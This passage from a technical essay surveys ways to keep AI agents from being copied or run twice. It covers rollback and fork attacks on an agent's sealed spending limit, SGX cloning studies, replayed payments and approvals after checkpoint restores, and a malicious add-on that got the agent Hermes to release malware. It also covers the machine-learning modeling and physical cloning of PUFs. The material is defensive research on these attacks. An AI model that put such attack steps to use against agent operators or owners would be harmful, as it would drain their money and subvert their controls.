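Intel's version is the *Platform Ownership Endorsement*. It uses a number that the owner can reset, so a cloud company can invalidate the old endorsement when it sells a used server. Intel now includes the endorsement in its attestation software, but it covers only Intel chips.

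The protocol in *Proof of Cloud*, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a TPM in the host machine. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the confidential VM includes a hash of the TPM's key in its attestation report to tie the VM to that TPM. A stricter version also checks the software that the host started with. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the attack the protocol has to prevent, in which someone runs the VM at home and forwards TPM requests to a real cloud server. Getting a signed statement from the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The protocol also requires cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM, and many don't.

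A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person before it is listed, and a majority must approve each entry. This spreads trust across several organizations but makes registration slow and expensive.

### Trusting an organization again

All of these schemes depend on someone guarding the machine. Sakurai states that TEE Anchor depends on trust in the organization's physical security. Flashbots, a company that runs trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, helped develop Data Center Execution Assurance. It argues that cloud customers were already trusting the data center and now at least know whom they are trusting.

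That is a real improvement for a hospital that rents servers from Google, because it has a contract and can sue. But some users adopted TEEs because they had nobody they could trust in this way. Flashbots itself runs machines to which traders upload their private trading programs. A trader may earn a year's income from one specialized strategy, and Flashbots could copy it if the TEE failed. Many blockchain networks let anonymous strangers contribute servers, on the theory that a valid attestation makes the owner's honesty irrelevant. WireTap advises such networks to restrict who can join, which requires someone to decide whom to admit.

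Using more operators doesn't solve this. If ten companies run the same program and compare results, they can catch a wrong answer as long as one of them is honest. But if all ten hold the key to an agent's memory, a thief needs the help of only one, as the attack on Secret Network showed. Each company could instead hold only a share of the secret, but that requires secure multi-party computation, which is slower.

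Governments can also order a company to give them access to its own servers. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, thinks that removing the host company from the trusted parties was the wrong goal. In a comment quoted in the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Glaze describes the purpose as making forced disclosure "technically too expensive". One employee can copy an ordinary VM without special equipment, but copying a confidential VM with an interposer requires people to install the device on a live server and collect the data, and any of them might reveal what the company did.

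## Allowing only one instance to act

An operator who can't read a protected agent's memory may still be able to start the agent twice. This often does no harm if only one instance can do anything that matters, such as spend money or accept a contract. The agent is then single-instance, even if many copies of its data exist. Limiting which instance can act is usually easier than preventing copies, because the services that carry out these actions run on machines the operator doesn't control.

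### An agent with 100 euros to spend

Suppose an owner allows an agent to spend €100. The agent keeps a running total in a sealed file and refuses any purchase that would take the total above €100. On Monday morning the total is zero, and the machine's operator saves a copy of the file.

The operator can now attack the limit by rollback. The agent spends €80 and saves its new total. The operator then stops the agent, restores Monday's file and restarts it. The restored file shows no spending, so the agent spends another €80. The operator can repeat this until the owner's money runs out.

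The operator can also fork the agent by starting two instances from Monday's file and sending them different requests. Each instance spends €100 and accurately records its own purchases. Neither breaks its rule, but together they spend €200 of the owner's money.

Sealing doesn't prevent either attack. It shows that the agent wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest one. Attestation doesn't help, since both instances pass it.

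The simplest remedy is to put €100 in a separate bank account, because the bank tracks the balance and will not pay out more than that, however many instances ask. But many of an agent's limits have no outside party like a bank to enforce them. For example, a password manager that allows five guesses before locking gives an attacker five more with every rollback or clone.

### Restored agents that pay twice

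Rollback also happens with honest operators. Many agent frameworks let users rewind an agent after a mistake, and some restore it automatically after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ACRFence* that such a rollback can make an agent repeat a payment.

Payment services normally guard against duplicate payments by asking for a unique reference number with each request and ignoring any request that repeats a number. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same request when they retry. But when a language model retries, it writes the request again from scratch, often with a new number, so the service treats it as a new payment.

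Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that they restored from a checkpoint and in none of the ten uninterrupted runs. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash on purpose and repeat it after each new payment.

Single-use approvals have the same weakness. In another test, an employee obtained a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, let the agent delete it, and rewound the agent to just before the deletion. The agent still had the approval and no record of having used it, so the employee could have it delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

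Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools, logs every irreversible action, and has a second language model judge whether a new request repeats an old one. They haven't built it yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be fooled.

A rollback can also restore only part of an agent's state. In *Safe to Resume?* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues attacked Nous Research's agent Hermes while it was cleaning malware out of a software project. Hermes removed the malware, scanned the project and recorded that the project had passed. A malicious add-on then caused an error, and the user rolled back the files to an earlier version that still contained the malware. Hermes still remembered the scan result, which was genuine but applied to the cleaned files, and released the infected version.

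According to Wu and colleagues, a snapshot of the agent's whole environment can avoid this kind of mismatch, but it can't reverse a payment. Little research has addressed these problems so far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any rollback mechanism.

### Duplicates inside protected hardware

The most thorough evidence on forking comes from research on Intel's SGX. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications, extending an analysis they first published in 2023.

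SGX blocks two ways of copying. The operator can't duplicate a running enclave's memory, because the processor records which enclave owns each encrypted page and won't assign a copy to another enclave. The operator also can't open an enclave's saved files on a second machine, because the sealing key depends on the chip.

But the operator can start the same program again on the same machine, as many times as the machine's resources allow, and every instance can open the same files. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no way to tell the instances apart.

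Briongos and colleagues found that 14 of the 72 applications were vulnerable to cloning, and sorted the attacks into three classes:

| Vulnerable applications | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 databases that keep their records of what is current only in memory | Connects each customer to a different instance | Customers see different versions of the same data |
| 7 applications that save their state to disk | Starts two instances from the same saved state | Both continue, and each produces a valid but different history |
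| 2 services that hide who sent which request | Gives each user a separate instance | The operator can tell whose request is whose |

Eleven of the 14 had no protection against any kind of forking. The other three (NeXUS, ShieldStore and BI-SGX) were protected against rollback but not clones. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable.

Cloning didn't apply as an attack on 46 of the remaining applications. These included all seven machine-learning applications, but those only trained or ran models. An agent that remembers its customers and spends money has more in common with the seven applications in the table's second row. The study was based mostly on papers, documentation and source code, so it shows how many designs had the flaw, not how many operators had exploited it.

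### How a clone gets past a counter

The three partly protected applications used a *monotonic counter*, a number stored in hardware that a program can raise but nobody can lower. Suppose the counter and the agent's file both contain 7 on Monday morning. After spending €80, the agent raises the counter to 8 and writes 8 in its new file. If the operator puts Monday morning's file back, the agent finds 7 in the file and 8 in the counter, and refuses to start.

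A clone can get around this if the operator starts both instances while the counter is still at 7. Each instance's file is current, so both act as if they have €100 to spend. As Briongos and Soriente (2023) explain in *No Forking Way*, the two must be running at the same time, between one save and the next. An instance that starts later will load the updated file and continue from there.

They carried out such an attack on BI-SGX, which stores research data and lets scientists run calculations on it. Other researchers had already found a rollback flaw in BI-SGX and proposed fixing it by using the counter to give each record a unique number. To store a record, the fixed program raised the counter, read it, and sealed the record with that number. The attackers started two instances and let both raise the counter, say from 7 to 9, before either read it. Both then read 9 and sealed different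 records under that number, so the operator could choose which record a scientist got.

A more careful program could check the number its own increase produced and stop if it wasn't the next one in sequence. The second of two clones would then stop at its first purchase. But the program would have to do this before every action, including answering a question, because a clone that only answers questions can still give people outdated information.

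Hardware counters are slow for this. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites measurements of 4 to 17 increases a second on SGX, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) adds that heavy use soon wears the counters out. That speed could be enough for an agent that waits several seconds for each answer from its model, but the counters might still wear out. A bigger obstacle is that SGX machines in the cloud don't offer these counters, according to Briongos and colleagues.

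One application in the study, Proof of Luck, did stop clones with counters alone. It reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, so neither a second instance nor any other program can get one.

Counters also hinder honest owners, who sometimes need to restore an older version after a bad update or a corrupted file. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Rebound, a system designed for this situation. It permits a rollback only if a policy authorizes it, and records each one in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

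### Letting someone else keep the record

A more complete remedy is to have a trusted outside party keep track of the latest state. Before acting, an instance sends that party a request to record its next step. The party accepts the first request that follows from the latest state and rejects any other. Eleven of the 72 SGX applications relied on an outside party. Nine of those 11 used a decentralized ledger, which eight of them needed anyway because they were blockchain applications.

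Briongos and Soriente consider trusted parties hard to find in practice. This is probably less of a problem for agents than for databases, because an agent that spends money already deals with a bank, and one that sends email already deals with a mail provider. Each of these companies would have to keep just one more number per customer, but it would be hard to get all of them to do it.

An application's customers can also detect forks themselves by comparing what they have seen. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) uses this method. It requires the customers to trust one another, which colleagues sharing a company database may do, but strangers using the same shopping agent have no reason to.

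A group of protected machines can also keep counters for one another. In *ROTE* (2017), an enclave needs responses from a majority of the group to read or raise a counter. An attacker can cheat only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. This method is much faster than a hardware counter, and its protection is strong unless one company owns all the machines.

The group can also be cloned during setup, and an attacker with two groups can fork every application that relies on them. ROTE therefore needs a trusted administrator to set up the group. A later system, Narrator, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. Each machine writes an identifier derived from its sealing key to the blockchain, and a second enclave with the same identifier does not join.

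ROTE also has no way to replace machines as they age. Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Nimble*, which keeps its record as a chain of hashes that enclaves can only add to. When it stores its data in a Microsoft cloud database, it handles several thousand requests a second with a delay of 30 milliseconds. Users can save time by recording updates in batches, but *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that a rollback between two batches goes unnoticed. In tests without batching, Rollbaccine's system handled changes to files 208 times faster than Nimble. Speed matters for a busy database, but a 30-millisecond delay is negligible for an agent that makes a few purchases a day.

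### Detecting a clone through the cache

Briongos and Soriente also built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave check for clones of itself on the same machine without help from an outside party. It uses the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that all programs on the chip share for recently used data.

The cache is divided into sets, and the memory address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. On the test machine, each set could hold 16 pieces. Every instance of the protected program uses the same group of sets. It puts, for example, 12 pieces of data in each set and repeatedly measures how long they take to read. If only one instance is running, its data fits and the reads are fast. Two instances need room for 24 pieces in each set, so they keep pushing each other's data out into slower memory, and both detect the delay.

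A hostile operating system might try to put the two instances' data in different cache sets. But it controls only part of each address, which lets it choose among only 16 sets in each section of the cache, and CloneBuster monitors all 16.

The clone detector's F1 score, which combines missed clones and false alarms, was 0.999 out of 1 in the best tests. When it protected BI-SGX on a machine that was also encoding video, it missed 0.04% of clones and raised false alarms 0.15% of the time. It slowed programs by less than 5% on average.

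CloneBuster did somewhat worse when other software was running in the background. With the simplest detector, 12 pieces of data per set and 256 readings per decision, it missed between 0.3% and 3.2% of clones and raised false alarms in 1.3% to 3.4% of decisions when there was no clone. Because 256 readings take only about 31 microseconds, an enclave that checked continuously would get hundreds of false alarms a second. CloneBuster is therefore better suited to short critical steps, such as the moment between raising a counter and saving a file, than to continuous checking.

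CloneBuster also has gaps. An operating system that slows down CloneBuster's clock can make slow readings look fast, and the current version doesn't prevent this. The enclave also needs to know which processor it is on, and the cloud company could lie about that. The researchers say they designed CloneBuster to resist an intruder who has taken over the operating system, not the cloud company. It can only find clones on the same machine, so it wouldn't notice if a thief loaded an unprotected agent's files onto another computer.

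### Counting signatures and changing keys

A service can look for clones, whatever machine they run on, by checking the messages it receives. Some security keys include a counter in everything they sign and raise it each time. The website stores the highest number it has received and flags a possible clone if the next one isn't higher.

Suppose the counter on an agent's key is at 41 when a thief copies the key. The agent signs in twice more, using 42 and 43. If the thief's copy then signs in with 42, the service can detect that two devices have the same key. But a thief who has extracted the key can send any number, such as 1,000. The service would accept that and detect a problem only when the real agent returned with 44. The mismatch would show that a clone exists, but not which of the two is the clone. If the service blocked whichever had the lower number, it would block the real agent.

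A key that changes at each login works similarly. The service sends a new random number each time, and both sides hash it with the old key to make the next one. A copy stops working as soon as the original logs in again. If the copy logs in first, it gets the new key and the original is locked out. WhatsApp's ratcheting credentials work roughly this way. Many websites do something similar with the tokens that renew a login. If someone reuses an old token, the service cancels the whole series and asks the user to log in again.

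With changing keys, only one of the two histories can continue, so the service gets a single active instance, though not necessarily the right one. A thief who copies the key and then destroys the original will never trigger an alarm, because no second instance remains to cause a conflict. Someone has to identify the rightful holder by other means, such as a phone call to the owner or a master key kept offline.

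### Fencing off the old instance

An owner who moves an agent to a new server wants the new instance to take over and the old one to stop, even if the old server was offline and later comes back. Database engineers solve this with *fencing*. The agent's authority has a number, and each handover raises it. If the old instance has number 7 and the new one has number 8, any service that has recorded the 8 will reject requests that carry a 7. This works without the old instance's cooperation, and without notifying it of the change.

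*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this to agents with the Continuity Kernel, a program that keeps the official record of an agent's state. Every proposed change must specify the exact state it follows. Suppose the official state is number 12, with nothing spent, and two clones each propose a state in which they have spent €100. The kernel accepts the first proposal as state 13. It rejects the second, which still lists state 12 as its predecessor when the official state is now 13.

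If the agent pays first and records the payment afterward, both clones can pay before the kernel rejects one of them. To prevent this, He and Yu recommend recording the intention to pay first and letting a separate program make the payment once the kernel has accepted that record.

During a handover, the kernel removes the old instance's right to make changes before giving that right to the new one. If something crashes in between, the agent has no active instance, which is inconvenient but safer than having two. Restoring a backup brings back the agent's old memories but leaves its current permissions unchanged, so a credential the owner has canceled stays canceled even if the backup was made before the cancellation.

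The researchers used a computer to check every sequence of up to seven steps in a simplified model of these rules. The check covered about 2.8 million states and found no violations. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it doesn't test what happens when a real database loses power halfway through a change. The kernel also controls only what passes through it, so a clone that has the bank password can go directly to the bank.

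### The Zhao and Zhao architecture

In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao proposed a broader design that divides an agent's lasting state into its *identity* (its name, relationships and values), its *memory* (including unfinished work) and its *body* (its code, prompts, tools and policies). The language model, computer and chat accounts aren't part of the agent in this scheme, so the owner can replace any of them and still have the same agent.

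They set out six conditions, or invariants, for a valid move:

1. The agent keeps its installed identity and its recorded ancestry.
2. Its memory continues from the earlier memory, with no silent reset.
3. It runs the same version of its body, unless someone has separately approved a change.
4. At most one cooperating instance has the authority to act as the agent.
5. If the new setup has different capabilities, the difference is visible and doesn't count as a change of identity.
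6. The names of the new model, computer or chat account don't replace the agent's own name.

A clone made from stolen files could meet all of these except the fourth, because copied memory doesn't carry authority with it.

The software begins the move by stopping new work and fencing the old instance. It then saves a checkpoint, confirms that the checkpoint is complete and compatible, connects the new model and accounts, loads the saved state, and runs final checks before the new instance takes over. The old instance must then stay fenced, even if its computer reconnects.

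Zhao and Zhao tried this with their own software, Enoch. They moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved it from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, body version and 22 old task numbers survived, and its authority number rose from 8 to 14.

In a second experiment, they moved small arithmetic tasks from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. A trial run and five regular round trips all succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In one more run, they killed the program that was waiting for Muse's answer. The task recovered and finished only once, and the software rejected a reply addressed to the interrupted request. The experiment moved an agent out of an installation 14 times, and each time the old installation would not start again.

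These results show that the fence works when the old instance runs the unmodified software. The tasks were simple, a person passed messages to Muse by hand, and nobody tried to run a rogue copy. The design also relies on a human operator when instances are on different computers. The operator must confirm that no other instance is active before reviving an old one.

Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover a malicious copy with working credentials. Slack and Telegram don't check Enoch's authority numbers, so a thief who has the agent's Slack token can post under its name. To stop such a copy, the service must check the numbers or cancel the token, or all services must consult an outside authority. The scheme would not have helped the victim of the OpenClaw theft, whose thief had this kind of copy. It does protect careful owners from their own accidents, such as an old server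 that restarts and begins answering email again.

### Which of two copies is the agent

All these methods pick one instance to continue, but is it the right one? *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) and *How to Count AIs* both discuss which of two copies is the original, but neither settles it. *How to Count AIs* also discusses whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself for one job is one agent or seventeen.

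Examining the copies doesn't show which one should be allowed to act, because they contain the same bits. Choosing the one on the original disk isn't always right either. When an owner moves an agent to a new laptop and erases the old one, nearly everyone would say that the agent has moved, although what remains is strictly a copy.

Zhao and Zhao define the agent as the instance that has both the right history and the authority to continue. This gives a definite answer as long as the authority is clear, and it's the answer a bank needs. But the answer depends on whoever assigns the authority. If a thief tricks the registry into recognizing a stolen copy, that copy has both the right history and recognized authority, so the definition also needs to specify who was entitled to assign it.

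The rival view is that both copies are the agent, because they share whatever made the original what it was. In *The Ann Arbor Architecture for Agent-Oriented Programming* (2025), the shared feature is memory. The paper treats an agent's memory as its program and describes cloning as a way for several versions of an agent to develop independently. *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025), a paper mainly about quantum mechanics, instead defines an agent by its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and counts two copies as the same agent if they share a policy.

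This view fits how people treat software, since nobody asks which of two installations of a chess program is the real one. It also explains why the owner of a lost agent would be glad to get a backup. But two copies of an agent that learns start to differ with their first separate conversation, so they may soon stop being the same agent by either standard. The policy version would also count a good enough imitation as the agent, even one built by a competitor, and an owner who switched models might end up with a different agent.

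*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes spreading an agent's identity over several separate stores so that the identity can survive damage to one of them. This doesn't help tell two copies apart, since someone can copy all the stores.

The disagreement makes little difference to the €100 limit. If only the authorized instance is the agent, the other may spend nothing, and if both are, they share the limit. Either way, their total spending must not exceed €100, and someone outside both instances has to keep count.

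It matters more for what a copy owns and owes. Gurney (2026, *Beyond Named Mechanisms*) simulated a small market in which 16 route-planning agents each had one exact copy. The simulation ran three times, each under different rules. In the first, each copy was a new business with its own account. In the second, a copy was only extra capacity that the original's owner licensed out and was paid for, and whichever instance did the work had no account. In the third, the copy was a successor that took over the original's commitments but not its money, and either one could fulfill a shared duty for both.

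All 64 tasks ended the same way at the same time under all three sets of rules, and the individual steps of the computation were also the same. But the first and third markets had 40 participants, and the second had 24 plus 64 temporary workers. Gurney didn't test which rules work better, and no task failed, so nobody had to pay for a broken promise. An owner who plans to run copies could choose such a set of rules in advance and tell the bank which one applies.

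## Devices and circuits that cannot be manufactured twice

Copies of a file contain the same bits, so a bank or a registry has to decide which copy may act. Chips made to the same design, however, always differ slightly, because some transistors come out faster or slower than others in a pattern that nobody can control. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit that turns this variation into bits, which a device can use as a fingerprint or as the source of a key.

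A PUF takes an input, called a *challenge*, and gives an output, called a *response*. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) defines it as a disordered physical system whose responses depend on tiny random structures that even the manufacturer can't reproduce. A TPM lacks this property because its maker could put the same secret seed in two chips. The maker of a PUF can still record its responses before selling it.

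### Fingerprints and keys

The simplest kind uses SRAM, the fast memory inside nearly every chip. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, explains how it works. Each memory cell is a loop of two small circuits that can settle in either of two states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell is in neither state, and slight differences between its transistors tip it toward one of them. Most cells settle in the same state every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip can derive a key from this pattern each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off.

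The pattern varies slightly each time the chip reads it. The survey *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF) for IoT Devices* (2022) lists an SRAM design in which two chips differed in 49.97% of their bits, close to the ideal 50%. But each chip was only 88% reliable, so about 12% of its bits could change between readings. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors.

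Suppose the chip has to recover a key bit of 1 using five cells that read 01101 at the factory. It repeats the key bit five times, giving 11111, and stores a string with a 1 wherever this differs from the cells, which is 10010. At a later start, one cell flips and the five read 01001. Comparing this with the stored string in the same way gives 11011, and since most of these bits are 1, the key bit is 1. The stored string can be public because, without the chip, nobody can tell whether the key bit is 1 and the cells read 01101, or the key bit is 0 and they read 10010.

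If 12% of the cells flip, this simple method still gets three or four bits of a 256-bit key wrong on average, so real chips use more cells and better codes.

An SRAM PUF has in effect one challenge, which is switching it on. Engineers call this a *weak* PUF and one with an enormous number of challenges a *strong* PUF, though the names don't refer to security. A bank can use a strong PUF to identify a device without any cryptography on the device. Before the device ships, someone sends it a few thousand random challenges and gives the bank a list of the challenges and responses. To check the device later, the bank sends a challenge from the list and compares the response with the recorded one, allowing for some noise. It uses each challenge only once, in case an eavesdropper has recorded the response.

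This works only if an attacker can't predict the responses. An attacker who can't rebuild an object may still be able to predict what it does, and this turned out to be easy for the best-known strong PUFs.

### Predicting a PUF with machine learning

In an *arbiter PUF*, two electrical signals race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals cross over at one stage or stay on their own paths. At the end, a circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrived first. With 64 stages, there are 2^64 possible challenges, so reading every response at a million per second would take almost 600,000 years.

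But the delays simply add up. If we write the response as +1 or −1, it is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅)

The w's are fixed numbers that depend on the delays in this particular chip. Each x is +1 or −1, depending on whether the signals cross an even or odd number of times from that stage onward, and anyone can compute it from the challenge. So 65 unknown numbers determine the chip's whole behavior.

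Rührmair and colleagues estimated these numbers by logistic regression, starting with a guess for the w's and repeatedly adjusting them to make the observed responses more probable. In simulations, 640 challenge-response pairs and 0.01 seconds of computing were enough to predict 95% of new responses. With 18,050 pairs and 0.6 seconds, the predictions were 99.9% correct. A real arbiter PUF repeats only about 95% of its responses when the temperature and voltage change, so a bank that tolerates the real chip's errors would also accept the model.

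Designers had already suggested running several arbiter PUFs side by side on the same challenge and outputting only whether an odd number of them gave a 1. This *XOR arbiter PUF* is harder to learn, as the simulated results for 64 stages and 99% accuracy show:

| Arbiter PUFs combined | Pairs needed | Computing time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
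| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

The computer cost less than €1,000. Adding more circuits would soon make the attack impractical, but it would also make the PUF too unreliable to be practical. If each circuit repeats its answer 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the combined answer of six circuits repeats only about 77% of the time. Using longer circuits is a better option. The 2010 attack failed against six circuits with 128 stages each.

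In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013) tested whether real chips are harder to predict than simulated ones. They used more than four million challenge-response pairs from real circuits, ten on reprogrammable chips and ten on purpose-built ones. They sent each challenge five times and took the majority answer to reduce noise. The single arbiter PUFs were about as easy to learn as in the simulations. The researchers could not learn the version with six circuits from the data they had, and estimated that they would need about 700,000 pairs. Most strong PUFs run at a few million cycles a second, so an attacker who has the device might collect that many quickly.

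The finished model is an ordinary program that anyone can copy, and it is small enough to fit in a counterfeit smart card that looks like the original. The physical object is still unique, but the bank sees only its answers.

### Cloning an SRAM PUF

Machine learning can't predict an SRAM PUF's pattern, because each cell's value is independent of the others. An attacker has to read the pattern from the chip. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues read the pattern from one chip and built a second chip with the same pattern, which they believed was the first physical clone of any PUF.

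They first recorded which way each cell of the target fell. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) describes how the team read the memory of an ATmega328P, a common microcontroller, by detecting the faint light its transistors emit. They did this without damaging the chip, by looking through its back, which had no protective sensors. Then they altered the cells of another chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut features a few nanometers wide. Slides from the team's talk, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues' *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), show how they disconnected or trimmed individual transistors so that each cell would fall the way they wanted. The clone gave the same response as the target, and its memory still worked normally.

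The PUF was the team's own proof of concept, not a commercial product. Ion-beam attacks also cost more than $100,000 and require specialists, according to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021). But most attackers could stop after the first step, because anyone who knows the start-up pattern can compute the key with ordinary software.

Helfmeier and colleagues found that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response of its SRAM PUF. Defenders of PUFs had hoped that opening a chip would disturb the random variation and destroy the key. But manufacturers want a PUF that gives the same key in a hot car and a cold warehouse, and a circuit that stable is also insensitive to tampering. A *coating PUF* avoids the problem by taking its key from a protective layer over the chip, so drilling through the layer changes the key.

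### New designs and new attacks

Strong PUFs have gone through a cycle of new designs and new attacks. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was broken in 2020, and a more elaborate design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Machine learning soon broke some PUFs that had passed standard randomness tests, so those tests are a poor guide to security. Even the XOR arbiter PUF was still facing new attacks in 2025, including one, cited in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026), in which the attacker chooses the challenges.

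A failed attack doesn't prove much, because the attacker may have used the wrong kind of model. Fei and colleagues therefore calculate how well any attacker could predict the next response from a given set of challenge-response pairs. They consider all the chips that could have produced those pairs and estimate how likely each response is among them. They applied this method to the older designs and to the configurable tristate PUF, which nobody has yet broken. The calculation assumes the attacker has only such pairs, so it gives no assurance against someone who measures the chip itself.

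*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) makes a related recommendation, that researchers report both the accuracy an attack reaches and the number of challenge-response pairs it needs. The number of pairs is more useful to a bank, because the bank can retire a device before it has answered that many challenges.

Another defense is to keep the responses secret. *InterPUF* (2026), a design for packages that combine several chips, scrambles each challenge before it reaches the PUF and releases only a hash of the response. Attacks on the complete design had low accuracy because the attacker never received the raw data. Rührmair and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that a secure hash stops this kind of attack unless the attacker can open the chip and tap the wire between the PUF and the hashing circuit. The chip must correct every error in the response before hashing it, because a single wrong bit changes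 the whole hash.

Optical PUFs may be harder to learn. Kilic, MacFarlane and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Resistant Amorphous Silicon Physically Unclonable Functions (PUFs)*, sent light into tiny silicon cavities where it scatters chaotically. Deep neural networks predicted the responses better than any other method the researchers tried, but did not break the PUF completely. Cavities whose output was less proportional to the input were more resistant. This fits the history of the arbiter PUF, which was weak because its delays add up.

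### Neural networks locked to one chip

Companies that sell devices with a neural network inside want to stop buyers from copying the network to cheaper hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three approaches: encrypting the weights so that only authorized hardware can use them, making the computation itself depend on a physical unclonable function (PUF), and building the weights permanently into the chip.

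*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) encrypts a network's weights with a PUF key. It uses a grid of *memristors*, components whose electrical resistance can be set and stays set without power. The grid first acts as a PUF and produces the key that encrypts the weights. The customer receives the encrypted weights and the challenge. When the customer runs the network, the grid answers the challenge again, which recreates the key, and the device decrypts and loads the weights. *RBNN* (2021) combines a key from an SRAM PUF with one issued to the user, so a stolen user key doesn't work on another device.

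A copy of the encrypted file is useless on any other chip, but the weights, like memory files encrypted with a TPM's help, are readable while in use. As Helfmeier and colleagues point out, an attacker can ignore the PUF, the key and the encryption, and read the data from the wires after the chip decrypts it. The copied weights then work anywhere. Memristors make this worse because they keep their data when the power is off.

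The second approach tries to avoid decryption. One scheme from 2025 stored the weights of a small network with some columns swapped, and the bits of a PUF key determined which ones. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) broke it in a couple of minutes. The attackers worked out the key one bit at a time by checking whether undoing a swap improved the network's accuracy, so they never had to try all combinations of bits. The scheme was vulnerable to this because a network with a few columns out of place usually still works a little, which lets an attacker tell when a guess is partly right. They recovered 85% of the key and a network that recognized handwritten digits with 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original.

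*Older and Wiser* (2024) needs no additional circuits. It deliberately ages the transistors in authorized chips so that they compute differently from new ones, and fits the network to the aged chips.

Building the weights into the chip leaves the customer no file to copy, but the factory can still print the same design on any number of chips. In all three approaches, the vendor had the weights as an ordinary file before locking them, so these approaches restrict the customer but not the vendor.

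### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, described a kind of computer that would have no portable file of learned weights. He calls today's software "immortal" because the same weights work on any suitable machine and survive the loss of one. A *mortal* computation learns on a particular piece of hardware and depends on its peculiarities. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's explanation that the learned values are useful only for that hardware, and that the computation "dies with the hardware".

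The purpose of using analog chips is to save energy, not to prevent copying. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) argues that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to make different machines behave identically. An analog chip can instead do arithmetic through the physical behavior of its circuits. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance (how easily it lets current through), and currents that meet in one wire add up. If the voltages represent inputs and the conductances represent weights, a grid of these components can multiply all the inputs by the weights at once, without moving the weights from memory to a processor.

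The components vary, however. Suppose one passes 10% more current than its setting should give. Training compensates by lowering the setting. If someone copies that setting to a second chip, where the corresponding component passes 5% too little current, the current is about 14% lower than on the first chip. Errors like this at millions of connections can ruin the network's answers.

Training such a chip requires a different algorithm. The usual one, backpropagation, calculates how each weight contributed to an error. This requires an accurate mathematical description of the network, which nobody has for an analog chip full of quirks. Hinton proposed the *forward-forward algorithm*, in which each layer learns from its own activity, adjusting its weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes that with methods like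 this, the chip also doesn't have to convert analog signals to digital ones for a backward pass.

The owner of a mortal computer has no file of weights to save, so they can't make a backup, return to last week's version or start ten copies for a busy day. A thousand digital copies of a model can each train on different documents and then combine what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Averaging would be meaningless for mortal computers, because the same weight does a different job in each analog chip. Mortal computers have to learn from each other by example, as people do, which is much slower.

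The amount of energy the owner would save is less clear. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the gains as theoretically substantial, but *Mortal Computation* (2023) lists how to measure the efficiency of such computers as an open question. Some savings don't require tying the weights to one device. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts Hinton's algorithm so that hardware can look up and add numbers instead of multiplying them. This simpler arithmetic saves energy on any chip, and the weights can still be copied.

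### Whether a mortal agent would be unclonable

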